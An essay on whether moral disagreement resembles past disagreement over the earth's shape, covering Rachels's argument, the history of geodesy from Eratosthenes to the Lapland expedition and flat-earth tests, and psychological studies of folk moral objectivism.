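# Are Moral Questions Like the Question of the Shape of the Earth?

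## What is the comparison, and what does it prove?

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. Moral disagreement has been a problem for it since antiquity. People hold opposite views on capital punishment, abortion, euthanasia and eating meat, both between and within societies, and many have concluded that such questions have no correct answers. Philosophers who resist that conclusion often compare moral questions to the question of the earth's shape, which people once disagreed about even though the earth had a shape all along.

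The most familiar version comes from "The Challenge of Cultural Relativism" (1986), a chapter in a best-selling ethics textbook by the American philosopher James Rachels. Rachels writes that people in some societies believe the earth is flat, while people in others believe it is "(roughly) spherical". Nobody infers from this that geography has no objective truth, only that the members of some societies are wrong. Rachels argues that we have no reason to think everyone must know the moral truth, if there is one, any more than everyone must know that the world is round.

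### The cultural differences argument

Rachels aimed the passage at a line of reasoning that he thought had made more people sceptical about ethics than any other. He introduced it with a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks at his court, who burned their dead, what it would take for them to eat their fathers' bodies. No sum of money would do, they answered. He then asked some Callatians, a people from India who did eat their dead fathers, whether they would burn them, and they were horrified. In the ninth edition of the textbook, which Rachels's son Stuart revised, Rachels and Rachels (2019) call the general form of the inference the "Cultural Differences Argument". It has one premise and a conclusion:

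- Premise: different cultures have different moral codes.
- Conclusion: morality contains no objective truth, and right and wrong are matters of opinion that vary between cultures.

An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. This one is invalid because its premise is about what people believe and its conclusion is about what is the case. Even if the Greeks and the Callatians disagreed about eating the dead, there may still have been a truth about it that one or both peoples missed. The flat earth example shows the problem with an argument of the same form, which has a true premise (societies have differed about the earth's shape) and a conclusion that everyone rejects (the earth has no particular shape).

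A defender of the argument can repair it by adding a premise. The University of Maryland's teaching handout *James Rachels* sets out a version with the premise that if moral codes differ between cultures, there is no objective moral truth. This premise makes the argument valid, but anyone who doubted the conclusion will doubt the premise too. The obvious way to support it is with a general principle that where people disagree, there are no facts. The shape of the earth refutes that principle, but not the added premise, which concerns only morality. Someone might still defend the premise by identifying a feature of moral disagreement that the disagreement about the earth lacked. J. L. Mackie, the best-known modern opponent of moral facts, took this approach. He granted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reports, that moral diversity does not directly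 imply the absence of moral facts, and argued instead from the explanation of that diversity.

Some people think it is wrong to raise and kill animals for food, though most do not. Rachels's reply shows that this disagreement does not prove, as the cultural differences argument claims, that the question has no right answer. A vegetarian may have noticed something her neighbours have missed, or she may be mistaken. The reply does not establish which, and it does not rule out that the question has no right answer.

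### How little the reply establishes

Rachels knew that the comparison does not rule out the conclusion that there is no objective moral truth. The 2019 edition says of this conclusion that "for all we have said, it could still be true", and the earlier edition calls its truth an open question.

A parallel from taste shows how much the concession matters. Suppose one diner thinks sushi is the best dish in the world and another cannot swallow it. It does not logically follow that deliciousness is subjective, for the reason Rachels gave: a premise about what people like does not establish a conclusion about what deliciousness is. A believer in objective deliciousness could therefore point to the flat earth with as much right as a believer in objective morality, but hardly anyone would take that as a reason to think that sushi is delicious whatever people's palates are like. *Defending Relativism*,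 an open textbook chapter from CCCOnline that uses the sushi example, observes that people can settle some disagreements by looking up the law or checking the temperature outside, but have no way to settle disagreements about taste. It concludes that disagreement by itself is not enough evidence for relativism.

In *Gastronomic Realism*, the philosopher Don Loeb (2003) argues that much of the reasoning in favour of moral facts would work about as well for facts about the value of food, and that the two views should be accepted or rejected together. He does not claim that this directly undermines belief in moral facts. Victor Moberger (2012) replies in *Filosofisk tidskrift* that if no positive argument supports gastronomic facts, one can ignore the parallels with the defensive manoeuvres of those who believe in moral facts. This seems right, but it helps believers in moral facts only if there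 is a positive argument for those facts. The flat-earth passage is itself a defensive manoeuvre, since it removes one bad reason for disbelief without giving a reason for belief.

If disagreement does not show that there is no moral truth, then believers in moral truth cannot cite agreement as proof that there is. The earth would still have been round if every society on record had believed it was flat. Likewise, if everyone approved of slaughterhouses, or everyone opposed them, their agreement would not prove that their view was correct.

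### A weak use and a strong use

People use the comparison in two ways, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The weak use supports only the claim that disagreement about a subject does not entail that the subject has no facts. One counterexample is enough to establish this, and the shape of the earth is one, since people have disagreed about it even though there is a fact of the matter. Even committed opponents of objective morality can accept this argument.

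In its strong use, the comparison supports a far more ambitious claim, that moral inquiry resembles inquiry into the shape of the earth. On this view, there is a fact, and people disagree because they lack evidence, reason badly or have an interest in not seeing it. As they overcome these failings, their opinions should converge on one answer. The British philosopher Derek Parfit hoped for something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people had pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time, after religion had long constrained it, and that it was not irrational to expect convergence like that in the sciences.

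In *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response*, Jesse Prinz, a philosopher at the City University of New York, rejects the comparison. He considers the reply that scientific theories differ too and that nobody thinks them all true, and answers, "This analogy fails". He argues that scientific theories differ because of inadequate observations or poor instruments, and that better observations and instruments bring agreement, whereas morality has no well-recognised standard by which people could test or correct their views. His objection challenges the resemblance between science and morality, but it does not show that the cultural differences argument works. Prinz himself says that explaining why morals vary is not enough to prove relativism.

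Critics such as Prinz expect that some moral disputes would outlast every improvement in knowledge. Part of the dispute over animals, for example, is about non-moral facts, which can be stated without moral words, such as whether fish feel pain, how hens behave in cages, and how a diet without meat affects human health. Suppose two people agreed on all such facts and made no error of reasoning, but one still thought it wrong to kill a pig for bacon and the other did not. Their disagreement would then be radical. If much moral disagreement is radical, the strong use faces a serious problem, because nobody supposes that the dispute about the earth would have survived complete information.

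Even if the strong use of the comparison fails, moral facts could still exist, because there might be facts about right and wrong that no human inquiry could reach. Few philosophers want to defend that position. Russ Shafer-Landau, who believes in moral facts himself, called it logically coherent but said it has "about zero appeal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The flat earth example is tempting partly because it suggests more than the logical point requires. Everyone who hears it already knows which side was right and roughly how people found out. A listener can accept this limited logical point and come away with the impression that moral questions also have an answer that someone will one day confirm by observation.

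### Plato on measuring and quarrelling

The contrast Prinz draws is very old. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* (available in English from the Perseus Digital Library), Socrates talks with Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a servant. Euthyphro has defined the holy as what is dear to the gods. Socrates gets him to agree that the gods quarrel, and asks what sort of disagreement leads to enmity. He says the two of them could soon settle a disagreement about which of two numbers was greater by arithmetic, one about size by measuring, and one about weight by weighing. The disagreements that make people enemies, Socrates suggests, are about "right and wrong, and noble and disgraceful, and good and bad".

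Socrates wants to refute a definition, and he does not go on to deny that there are truths about right and wrong. If the gods disagree about what is right, then some of them love what others hate, and Euthyphro's definition makes the same act both holy and unholy. A few lines later, Socrates says that nobody in a law court argues that a person who has done wrong should escape the penalty. People argue about who did wrong, what he did and when. Some of these are ordinary questions of fact, which witnesses might settle. But Socrates adds that people also disagree about whether a particular act was right or wrong, and he offers no way to settle that as scales settle a dispute about weight. Two people can likewise agree that needless cruelty is wrong, know exactly how a steer spent its last day, and still disagree about whether the slaughterman did anything wrong.

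Plato's contrast concerns ways of ending disputes, so it does not show that moral questions lack answers. A question can have an answer that nobody can find. A definite number of people were alive on the day Socrates died, for example, but no one will ever count them. And scales end a quarrel only between people who already accept that scales show what weighs more. The contrast does make it fair to ask anyone who favours the strong use what settles moral disputes in the way that measuring settles disputes about size.

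### What "mind-independent" means

Later in the same conversation, Socrates asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro answers that they love it because it is holy, which makes holiness independent of the gods' attitudes. The modern debate is about whether moral truth is likewise independent of human attitudes. A truth is mind-independent when nothing that anyone believes, feels, wants or would agree to makes it true. Some authors call such truths "stance-independent".

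David Enoch, a philosopher who defends mind-independent moral truth, proposes a test for it in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* (2014). He asks whether something would still be so if people's beliefs and practices were very different. Top hats are out of fashion, but they would be in fashion if everyone wore them and thought them smart. Smoking, however, would cause cancer even if everyone thought it harmless, and the earth would be round whatever people believed. Enoch thinks the wrongness of sex discrimination is equally independent of opinion, since a society that unanimously approved of it would be mistaken. Most people who object to raising animals for slaughter would presumably also say that the practice would still be wrong if they were talked out of their objection.

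The test has to cover attitudes as well as beliefs, a point Moberger makes against Loeb, who defined moral facts as facts independent of our beliefs. Suppose an act's wrongness consisted simply in somebody's disliking it. People can misjudge their own feelings, so the dislike could exist even if nobody believed it did. The wrongness would then be independent of belief, but it would still depend on a mind. Only attitudes towards the thing being judged count. If killing a pig is wrong because the pig suffers, the wrongness depends on the pig's mind, but not on what anybody thinks of killing pigs.

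The test shows how people understand their moral claims, but it leaves open whether the claims are true. Enoch acknowledges this when he says that morality aspires to objectivity but may or may not achieve it. He compares morality to religion. Many believers hold that the doctrines of their faith would be true even if they had stopped believing them. That tells us what the world would have to be like for the doctrines to be true, but it does nothing to refute atheism.

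### The main positions

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a dispute between Jane, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. For a realist, this is like a dispute over whether the earth is more than four thousand years old. Jane and Eric cannot both be right, and neither can become right by persuading everyone else.

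Realism presupposes cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs and can be true or false. Expressivists reject cognitivism and hold that moral judgements express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. On their view, Jane's judgement is more like a settled opposition to eating meat than an opinion about the age of a planet, and she and Eric still disagree, but in the way two people do when they want incompatible things.

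A cognitivist can also reject realism. Error theorists such as Mackie hold that moral claims are attempts to state mind-independent moral facts, and that there are no such facts. On this view, Jane's claim that eating meat is wrong is false, and so is a farmer's claim to have a moral right to slaughter his own cattle. Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as that of a society. If Jane and Eric speak from different standards, both may be speaking the truth, which is what Prinz believes about moral conflicts in general.

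Constructivism is harder to classify. Constructivists hold that moral truths exist but are determined by what follows from some practical standpoint or procedure, such as the principles people would agree to under fair conditions. On this view, the slaughter of animals could be wrong even if every living person approved of it, which seems to be what Enoch's question about other beliefs and practices requires. But its wrongness would still depend on what people would agree to, so it would not be mind-independent in the way the shape of the earth is.

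## How was the question of the shape of the earth settled?

In its strong use, the comparison implies that a dispute like the one over killing animals for food could end the way the dispute about the earth's shape did. Astronomers in the Greek tradition had agreed on a sphere more than two thousand years before anyone saw the whole earth from space, so seeing the planet's shape directly did not settle the question.

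### Shadows and stars

Early Greek thinkers disagreed about the earth's shape, and some argued that it was flat. In *On the Heavens*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle offered two observations against them. The first was that the earth's shadow on the moon during a lunar eclipse always has a curved edge, whereas the line between the moon's bright and dark parts over a month is sometimes straight and sometimes curved in either direction. A sphere casts a round shadow whatever direction the light comes from, but a flat disc would do so only when the sun shone on it squarely, and would otherwise cast a narrower, oval shadow.

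His other observation is that the stars change as one travels north or south. People in Egypt and around Cyprus can see some stars that people further north never see, and some stars that never set in the north rise and set in Egypt. If the earth were a plain lying under very distant stars, everyone would see the same ones. Aristotle noticed that even a short journey makes a difference, and inferred that the sphere is "of no great size". He reported that mathematicians put its circumference at 400,000 stades. (A stade, or stadium, was a Greek unit of a little under 200 metres.)

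He also argued from theory that earthy matter naturally moves towards the centre of the universe, and that pieces pressing in from all sides would form a ball. This physics is wrong, but his evidence from eclipses and the stars does not depend on it. Other evidence came from sailors. The geographer Strabo, whom Athanase Papadopoulos (2022) quotes in *Clairaut, Euler and the figure of the Earth*, pointed out that the curve of the sea hides distant lights at eye level, and that they become visible when either the light or the observer is higher up.

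### Measuring the sphere

In the third century BC, Eratosthenes, who directed the library at Alexandria, worked out the earth's circumference. His own account is lost, but a later textbook writer, Cleomedes, summarised the method. Roger Pearse reproduces that summary in English on his website.

At noon on the summer solstice the sun is directly overhead at Syene, now Aswan in southern Egypt, and an upright pointer there casts no shadow. At the same moment a pointer in Alexandria, to the north, does cast one. The angle between the pointer and the sun's rays is one fiftieth of a circle, or 7.2 degrees. Now imagine a line running down through each pointer to the centre of the earth. Because the sun's rays reach both cities parallel to one another, the angle at which the two lines meet is the same as the shadow angle at Alexandria. The journey between the cities therefore covers one fiftieth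 of the way round the earth. Eratosthenes took the distance to be 5,000 stades, so the whole circumference is

50 × 5,000 = 250,000 stades.

The calculation needs some elementary geometry and three assumptions: that Alexandria lies due north of Syene, that the distance between them is right, and that the sun's rays are parallel. None of these is exactly true. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1860 put the error in the first at about three degrees of longitude. The effect of the third is small, as Christián Carman and James Evans show in *The Two Earths of Eratosthenes* (2015). Ancient sources credit Eratosthenes with a distance to the sun of only about 102 times the earth's radius, which is far too small. Even at that distance, the circumference rises only to about 252,000 stades, the figure most ancient authors give for his result. The accuracy of his result depends on the length of his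 stade, which historians still dispute.

Cleomedes describes a second method, which the philosopher Posidonius based on the star Canopus. At Rhodes, Canopus just reaches the horizon, while at Alexandria it rises one forty-eighth of a circle above it. Posidonius also took the distance between the two places to be 5,000 stades, and multiplied it by 48 to get a circumference of 240,000 stades. The two results are close partly by luck, since both men relied on a suspiciously round distance, and Pearse notes that the distance from Rhodes is too large.

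Eratosthenes assumed that the earth was round, though people often say he proved it. A believer in a flat earth can accept his shadow measurements and explain them by a small, nearby sun. Chinese scholars of the second century BC used shadows in this way to calculate the height of the sky above a flat earth. With Eratosthenes's numbers, the height of such a sun is 5,000 stades divided by the tangent of 7.2 degrees, or about 39,600 stades. *Height of Sun FE* (2026), from NMSR, a sceptics' group in New Mexico, puts it at 3,940 miles.

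Measuring the shadow angle in a third city can distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose the city lies due north of Syene and five times as far away as Alexandria. On a sphere the shadow angle is proportional to the distance, so it should be 36 degrees. On a flat earth with the sun at 39,600 stades, it should be only about 32. A flat earth could account for a measurement of 36 if the sun were at about 34,400 stades, but that height doesn't fit the measurement at Alexandria. A single radius for the sphere fits all the measurements. On a flat earth, as NMSR point out, different measurements put the sun at different heights, although all observers are looking at the same sun.

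### Flattened or elongated?

In the late seventeenth century, astronomers began to doubt that the earth was a perfect sphere. The first clue came in 1672, when the French astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum that beat once a second had to be shorter in Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris. This suggested that gravity was weaker at Cayenne. Isaac Newton argued in 1687 that because the earth spins and had been fluid when it formed, it must bulge at the equator and flatten at the poles. He calculated that its diameter was one part in 230 shorter from pole to pole than across the equator.

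French surveyors found the opposite. The Paris astronomer Jacques Cassini completed a survey of the north–south line through France in 1718. He concluded that the earth was elongated at the poles, because a degree of latitude seemed to be shorter in the north of the country than in the south (James Lequeux, *Geodetic Arcs, Pendulums and the Shape of the Earth*, 2020).

The length of a degree of latitude shows how sharply the ground curves. A traveller going north has covered one degree when the pole star has risen by one degree. On a perfectly flat surface, the star would never rise, because it is so distant. Where the ground curves gently, the traveller has to go further to see it rise by a degree, so degrees are longest where the earth is flattest. If Newton was right, degrees should lengthen towards the poles, and if Cassini was right, they should shorten.

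The expected differences in the length of a degree of latitude were small. For a slightly flattened earth, a degree at the pole is longer than one at the equator by about three times the flattening. Newton's flattening of 1/230 implies a difference of about 1.3 per cent, or some 740 toises in 57,000 (a toise was just under two metres). Between the northern and southern halves of France, the difference would be only about 50 toises. The mathematician Pierre-Louis de Maupertuis explained in his *Memoir Read Before the Royal Academy of Sciences* (1737) that errors of observation could hide the difference between neighbouring degrees, so surveyors had to compare degrees as far apart as possible.

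The French Academy of Sciences sent one expedition to Peru in 1735, to a region now in Ecuador, and another to Lapland in 1736, under Maupertuis. *Why does the meter beat the second?*, a history of the metre, gives the results as 57,438 toises to the degree in Lapland and about 56,750 in Peru. An earlier survey near Paris had given 57,060. Degrees lengthened towards the pole, so Newton was right about the direction of the flattening.

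The quarrel was part of a wider contest in France between followers of Descartes and followers of Newton, and Papadopoulos quotes a letter in which Voltaire compared it to a small civil war. Yet it ended within a few years, partly because Cassini's own son, César-François, measured the French line again. He reported in 1740 that his father's survey contained a slight error and that the earth was flattened after all.

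The winning side had also made mistakes. According to Lequeux, later work showed that the Lapland party had been too hasty and that its results were far from perfect. Combined with the Paris degree, the Lapland figure implies a flattening more than twice the modern value of about 1/298. *Observations on the Measurement of Three Degrees of the Meridian* records that the Swedish Academy of Sciences sent its own surveyors back to Lapland between 1801 and 1803 to check the figure with better instruments. The error affected the estimated amount of flattening, but even without the Lapland result, the Peru survey and the corrected French survey supported the same general shape.

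### How wrong was the sphere?

Estimates of the flattening then drew closer together, although they came from different kinds of evidence. Lequeux reports that French surveyors in the 1790s used a value of 1/335, based on gravity measurements, and that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived 1/305 from the motion of the moon. George Everest, who directed the survey of India, combined Indian and European measurements of degrees and got 1/300.8. By then, surveyors had gradually come to accept that every north–south line on the earth has its own curvature, as the German article *Die weltweit erste Messung einer Lotabweichung in der Länge* (2013) describes. No perfectly symmetrical figure, including a flattened sphere, therefore fits the planet exactly.

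In his essay "The Relativity of Wrong", the writer Isaac Asimov (1989) said that people who thought the earth was flat were wrong, and so were people who thought it was spherical. But anyone who thinks the two views are equally wrong, he said, holds a view that is "wronger than both of them put together". He was answering a correspondent whose view was similar to the idea that science merely replaces one error with another.

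The sizes of the errors support his view. After one mile, a level line drawn from where you stand is about eight inches above the earth's surface. The gap would be zero on a flat earth and eight inches everywhere on a perfect sphere. On the flattened earth, measured north to south, it ranges from about 7.97 inches at the poles to 8.05 at the equator. The step from flat to spherical was therefore about a hundred times as large as the next correction. The flat earth was a reasonable mistake, because eight inches in a mile is very hard to notice in hilly country and a builder can safely ignore it.

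So the word "roughly" matters in Rachels's statement that the earth is "(roughly) spherical". An inquiry can settle a question without reaching a final description, as long as later corrections keep most of the earlier one.

### People who were not persuaded

*Experiments on Earth Curvature* (1908) recounts that in 1870 a flat-earth believer named John Hampden bet £500 that nobody could show the surface of any inland water to be convex. Alfred Russel Wallace accepted the bet. He had discovered evolution by natural selection independently of Darwin and had once worked as a surveyor. In his letters to Hampden, Wallace suggested using a straight stretch of canal or a lake in Wales, with a magazine editor, a surveyor or a civil engineer as referee.

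They chose the Old Bedford Canal in eastern England. According to *Bedford Level Experiment Confirmed the Curvature of the Earth*, from FlatEarth.ws, Wallace put a black band on one bridge, a telescope on another six miles away, and a pole with two discs halfway between them. The telescope, the band and the upper disc were at the same height above the water. If the water were flat, the three would line up. If it curved as it would on a globe, the upper disc would appear about six feet above the line from the telescope to the band, or a little less because air near the surface bends light downwards. Through the telescope, both discs appeared above the band.

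The editor of *The Field* declared Wallace the winner. Hampden had accepted a fair test in advance, but the result did not change his mind. He accused Wallace of cheating, and death threats and libels followed, according to the wiki article *Bedford Level experiment*. Gizmodo's *A Historic Experiment Shows Why We Might Not Want to Debate Fanatics* says the campaign against Wallace lasted twenty years.

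The Sunday Tribune's *Flat Earthers admit defeat after Antarctica trip proves them wrong* (2024) reports that flat-earth belief revived in the late 2010s and spread on YouTube during the pandemic. In December 2024 Will Duffy, a pastor from Colorado, took four flat-earthers and four defenders of the globe to Antarctica to see whether the sun stays up for 24 hours in the southern summer. If the earth is a globe, the sun must stay up, because the earth's tilt keeps the far south in sunlight all day. On the usual flat-earth map, Antarctica is a rim around the edge of the world and the sun circles above the middle, so the sun should disappear from any part of the rim for some of each day. IFLScience's *What happened during Flat Earthers' Final Experiment in Antarctica* reports that Duffy promised to concede that the earth was flat if the sun did not stay visible for the full 24 hours.

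The sun did not set. Jeran Campanella, a well-known flat-earth YouTuber, said that he had been "pretty sure" there was no 24-hour sun and that he had been wrong. He also acknowledged that his flat-earth model no longer worked, according to the encyclopaedia entry *The Final Experiment (expedition)*. Most of the flat-earthers accepted the midnight sun but still denied that it proved the earth was a sphere, IFLScience reported in an earlier article.

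That response is logically open to them. The prediction that the sun would set depended on both a flat earth and a particular path for the sun, so a believer can give up the path and keep the flat earth. Another believer might suppose that a dome overhead bends the sunlight, or that the film is fake. A conspiracy theory had already encouraged suspicion by claiming that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept visitors away to protect the "myth" of the midnight sun. No observation can force someone to abandon a theory if they are willing to add assumptions without limit.

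Such additions tend to require further repairs, however, because the sun's new path must also fit the shadows in Egypt, the seasons in Europe and the times of sunrise in Australia. On a globe, the tilt that explains the seasons also explains the midnight sun. One can ask whether the standards of evidence that count against endless repairs are themselves objective, but that question bears mainly on the comparison with mathematics. People also have motives for making the repairs. A speaker in a Real Science Radio interview with Duffy said that for most flat-earthers the belief is "inextricably tied to their identity".

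The question of the earth's shape is therefore settled even though some people still dispute it. A critic of moral realism cannot fairly demand unanimity in ethics when geography does not have it. But a realist cannot simply treat those who disagree about slaughtering animals as flat-earthers either, because the case against the flat-earthers rests on more than their being outnumbered. Five features of the inquiry did the work, and any supposed moral counterpart of measurement would have to supply something like them:

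- Agreed tests. Newton's followers and Cassini's both accepted that the length of a degree would decide between them, and they accepted this before anyone had been to Lapland.
- Independent methods with one result. Pendulums, surveying chains and the motion of the moon are open to different errors, so a shared mistake is an unlikely explanation of their agreement.
- Causal contact with the object. The earth's shape affects where shadows fall and how far a surveyor must walk to cover a degree. With a different shape, the readings would have been different.
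- Errors that can be explained. Investigators could say why the ground looks flat and could find the fault in Cassini's survey by repeating it. They did not have to assume that their opponents were mistaken merely because they disagreed.
- Successful prediction. Newton inferred the flattening from his theory of gravity half a century before the expeditions measured it, and they could have proved him wrong.

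## Do people treat moral questions as they treat factual ones?

Many realists think the burden of proof falls on those who doubt that there are moral facts, because moral questions already strike people as questions of fact. Even Mackie accepted that doubters bear this burden. Psychologists have now run dozens of studies on how moral questions strike people.

### The spinach test

Enoch argues for the head start with a joke he borrows from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A child who hates spinach says he is glad he hates it, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child would have no reason to avoid spinach if he liked it, but he still judges it by his current dislike.

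Suppose a woman says she is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the earth was at the centre of the universe, which is false. This isn't funny, because the earth's position does not depend on her beliefs, so she can hold it fixed while she imagines being wrong about it. Enoch's third speaker is glad he grew up in the late twentieth century, because in the eighteenth he would have accepted slavery and racism, which are wrong. Enoch finds this about as unfunny as the remark about astronomy, and concludes that we treat the wrongness of racism as independent of our attitudes.

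Racism is an easy example because hardly any of Enoch's readers will defend it. Eating meat is more contested, and people avoid it for reasons of both taste and morality. "I'm glad I can't stand bacon, because if I liked it I'd eat it, and it's revolting" works the same way as the spinach joke. "I'm glad I didn't grow up on a pig farm, because I'd have seen nothing wrong with killing pigs, and it is wrong" is not a joke, even to a listener who disagrees that killing pigs is wrong. A farmer could say the reverse about not having been raised vegetarian, and that would not be funny either. The test therefore seems to work for a contested claim, though it does not show which side is right. The result may also depend on who takes the test. Some vegetarians say that eating meat is wrong for them but that other people must decide for themselves, and they might find the pig-farm remark slightly comic.

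The lack of laughter also has more than one possible explanation. The child's dislike of spinach gives him a reason to avoid it only while the dislike lasts, but some attitudes are different. A father who loves his children does not want to become someone who neglects them, although he might not mind neglecting them if he stopped loving them. He can say he is glad he loves them, because otherwise he would neglect them, and nobody will laugh. An expressivist can say that opposition to killing pigs is an attitude of this kind. The test counts against the view that moral judgements are like tastes in food, but it does not show that they are beliefs about mind-independent facts.

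Enoch has a companion test based on how a disagreement feels from the inside. He asks readers to imagine arguing about abortion, and to consider whether it feels like arguing over whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate or over whether human actions contribute to global warming. To him it feels exactly like the argument about global warming, and he predicts that his readers will say the same. The evidence suggests that abortion was a poor example to choose.

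### Must one of them be mistaken?

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) compared moral statements with statements of fact, convention and taste. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates said how far they agreed with 26 statements and whether each was true, false or an opinion. In the second, 71 undergraduates and five students from a theological seminary said instead whether there could be a correct answer about each statement's truth. The answers varied widely, even among the moral statements.

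| Statement (paraphrased) | Kind | "True", first experiment | "Can have a correct answer", second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earth is not at the centre of the known universe | Fact | 92% | 85% |
| Humans evolved from earlier primates | Fact | 68% | 83% |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | Moral | 61% | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | Moral | 54% | 79% |
| Giving much of one's income away anonymously is good | Moral | 36% | 51% |
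| Assisted death is permissible | Moral | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible | Moral | 2% | 22% |
| Driving round a blind corner on the wrong side is wrong | Convention | 86% | 83% |
| Wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong | Convention | 18% | 36% |
| Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | Taste | 3% | 17% |

For each student, the experimenters then picked statements, two of them moral, on which the student had a fairly strong view, and told the student that someone else disagreed. The students could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, or that they themselves might be mistaken. Goodwin and Darley counted an answer as fully objective if the student had said that the statement was true or false (or, in the second experiment, that it could have a correct answer) and thought that someone was mistaken. For moral statements, 50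 of 100 answers were fully objective in the first experiment and 107 of 152, or 70 per cent, in the second. On a three-point scale of objectivity, the second group's answers averaged 2.70 for facts, 2.60 for morality, 1.97 for conventions and 1.43 for taste.

The 70 per cent figure, which writers often cite as evidence that ordinary people are moral realists, is a share of answers, not of people, and covers only statements on which the students had firm opinions. When asked whether there could be a correct answer about each of the eight moral statements, only nine of the 76 participants responded the same way for all eight. On abortion, Enoch's own example, 78 per cent said there could not. Enoch might reply that filling in a questionnaire is not the same as taking part in an argument. But he predicted what readers would notice when they reflected, and these students had been asked to reflect.

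The table also shows that "true" does not mean "mind-independent". The students called the statement about the blind corner true more often than any moral statement, even though countries choose which side of the road is the right one. And 28 per cent called human evolution an opinion, which suggests that some use "opinion" for anything people argue about. The students were also very sure of themselves. Only one of the 157 fully objective answers about morality came from a student who accepted that they might be the one who was mistaken.

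### Judges from distant cultures

In Goodwin and Darley's experiments, the person who disagreed was another participant. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) suspected that this had shaped the results. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, we assume that one of them is wrong, but an American and an Australian who disagree may both be right. People who know this could still seem to believe in an absolute truth about the seasons if researchers asked them only about disagreements between Americans.

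The team gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York two stories, one about a man who kills his child because he finds it unattractive and one about a man who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. In each case, one of the students' classmates thinks the act is wrong and a second judge thinks it is permissible. Depending on the participant, the second judge was an ordinary student called Sam, a member of an Amazonian warrior tribe called the Mamilons, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial who has no interest in love or friendship and wants only to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one judge must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Ratings from 151 students in Singapore fell in the same order, though the effect was weaker.

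Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, replicated this result with 615 American adults and offered a different explanation. They asked participants what they had assumed about the second judge, and many doubted that the alien knew the victim did not want to be stabbed. On that assumption, the two judges were evaluating different acts, and a firm realist could say both were right. For example, a Mamilon who takes the stabbing for a ritual between willing participants does not contradict an American who takes it for an assault.

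Sousa and colleagues therefore rewrote the stories so that the child was healthy and the passer-by innocent and unwilling. They also replaced the rating scale with three options: only the judge who condemns the act is correct, both judges are correct, or there is no truth of the matter. Of 244 new participants, 82 per cent said only the condemning judge was correct when the other judge was American, 74 per cent when he was a Mamilon and 53 per cent when he was a Pentar. In a further study of 238 people, 48 per cent gave this answer when the other judge was an alien who did not understand that humans find being stabbed painful and undesirable, and 70 per cent did when the alien understood this but could not feel pain.

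This shows that much of the apparent relativism came from doubts about whether the judges had the same act in mind. But 23 per cent still said that the American and the alien who understood pain were both correct. The answer options are also flawed, because almost everyone thinks it wrong to stab a stranger to test a knife, and a participant could choose "only Sam is correct" simply to condemn the stabbing, without any view about what makes the condemnation true.

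Sousa and colleagues think people are more likely to treat a moral question as objective when they see an injustice. They told another group that Mamilons approve of killing healthy but unattractive children, and 92 per cent agreed that such a killing was wrong whatever the cultural norms. When the child had a deadly, contagious disease, only 37 per cent agreed. If the same holds for animals, people who think slaughter wrongs a pig should treat the matter as objective far more often than people who think it merely unpleasant.

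### What does "both can be right" mean?

Sousa and colleagues' objection is one of several reasons to doubt that people who answer "both can be right" are expressing a view about moral truth. They may mean only that both positions are understandable. One participant in the study said that each judge's opinion was "consistent" with that judge's values, and that whether the opinion was right was "entirely different". A realist can accept this, because it describes the two judges' psychology.

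Tolerance may also play a part. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes research in which people who scored higher on openness to experience, a standard personality trait, were more likely to say that when two people disagree about a moral question, neither has to be wrong. Such people may find it easier to imagine other moral outlooks and so become relativists, or they may just dislike telling others that they are mistaken.

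Uncertainty is harder to assess. Someone can have no idea whether Mars is bigger than Venus and still be sure that there is a fact about it, so "I don't know" should be distinct from "there is no answer." Goodwin and Darley's students separated the two to some extent, since they agreed strongly with many statements of taste but still called them opinions. But the more strongly they agreed with a moral statement, the more objective they took it to be (a correlation of 0.53 in the second experiment).

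Other errors make people look more realist than they are. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, point out that when two people from the same culture disagree, a cultural relativist should also say that one of them is mistaken, because their culture's standard settles the matter. Goodwin and Darley's answer "surely mistaken" therefore cannot distinguish relativists from realists. Pölzler and Wright add that the question may be too abstract for most people to have a view on it until a researcher asks.

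### Mostly non-realist answers

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to avoid these problems by first teaching participants some metaethics. They explained the difference between a moral judgement, such as that eating meat is wrong, and a claim about what moral judgements are, and then tested whether people had understood. They recruited 172 people online and at the College of Charleston in South Carolina, and kept 117 after removing those who had rushed, failed attention checks or copied explanations from the internet.

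One task asked participants what morality most resembles, which bears directly on the comparison with the shape of the earth. Only 10 per cent chose science or mathematics, whose facts we discover and cannot change, while 46 per cent chose social conventions, 28 per cent personal taste and 11 per cent religion. Across the tasks about morality in general, 77 per cent of answers were non-realist, excluding one task that asked only whether moral sentences can be true or false. For ten particular moral statements, 89 per cent of answers were non-realist. Half the participants were consistently non-realist, and none was consistently realist.

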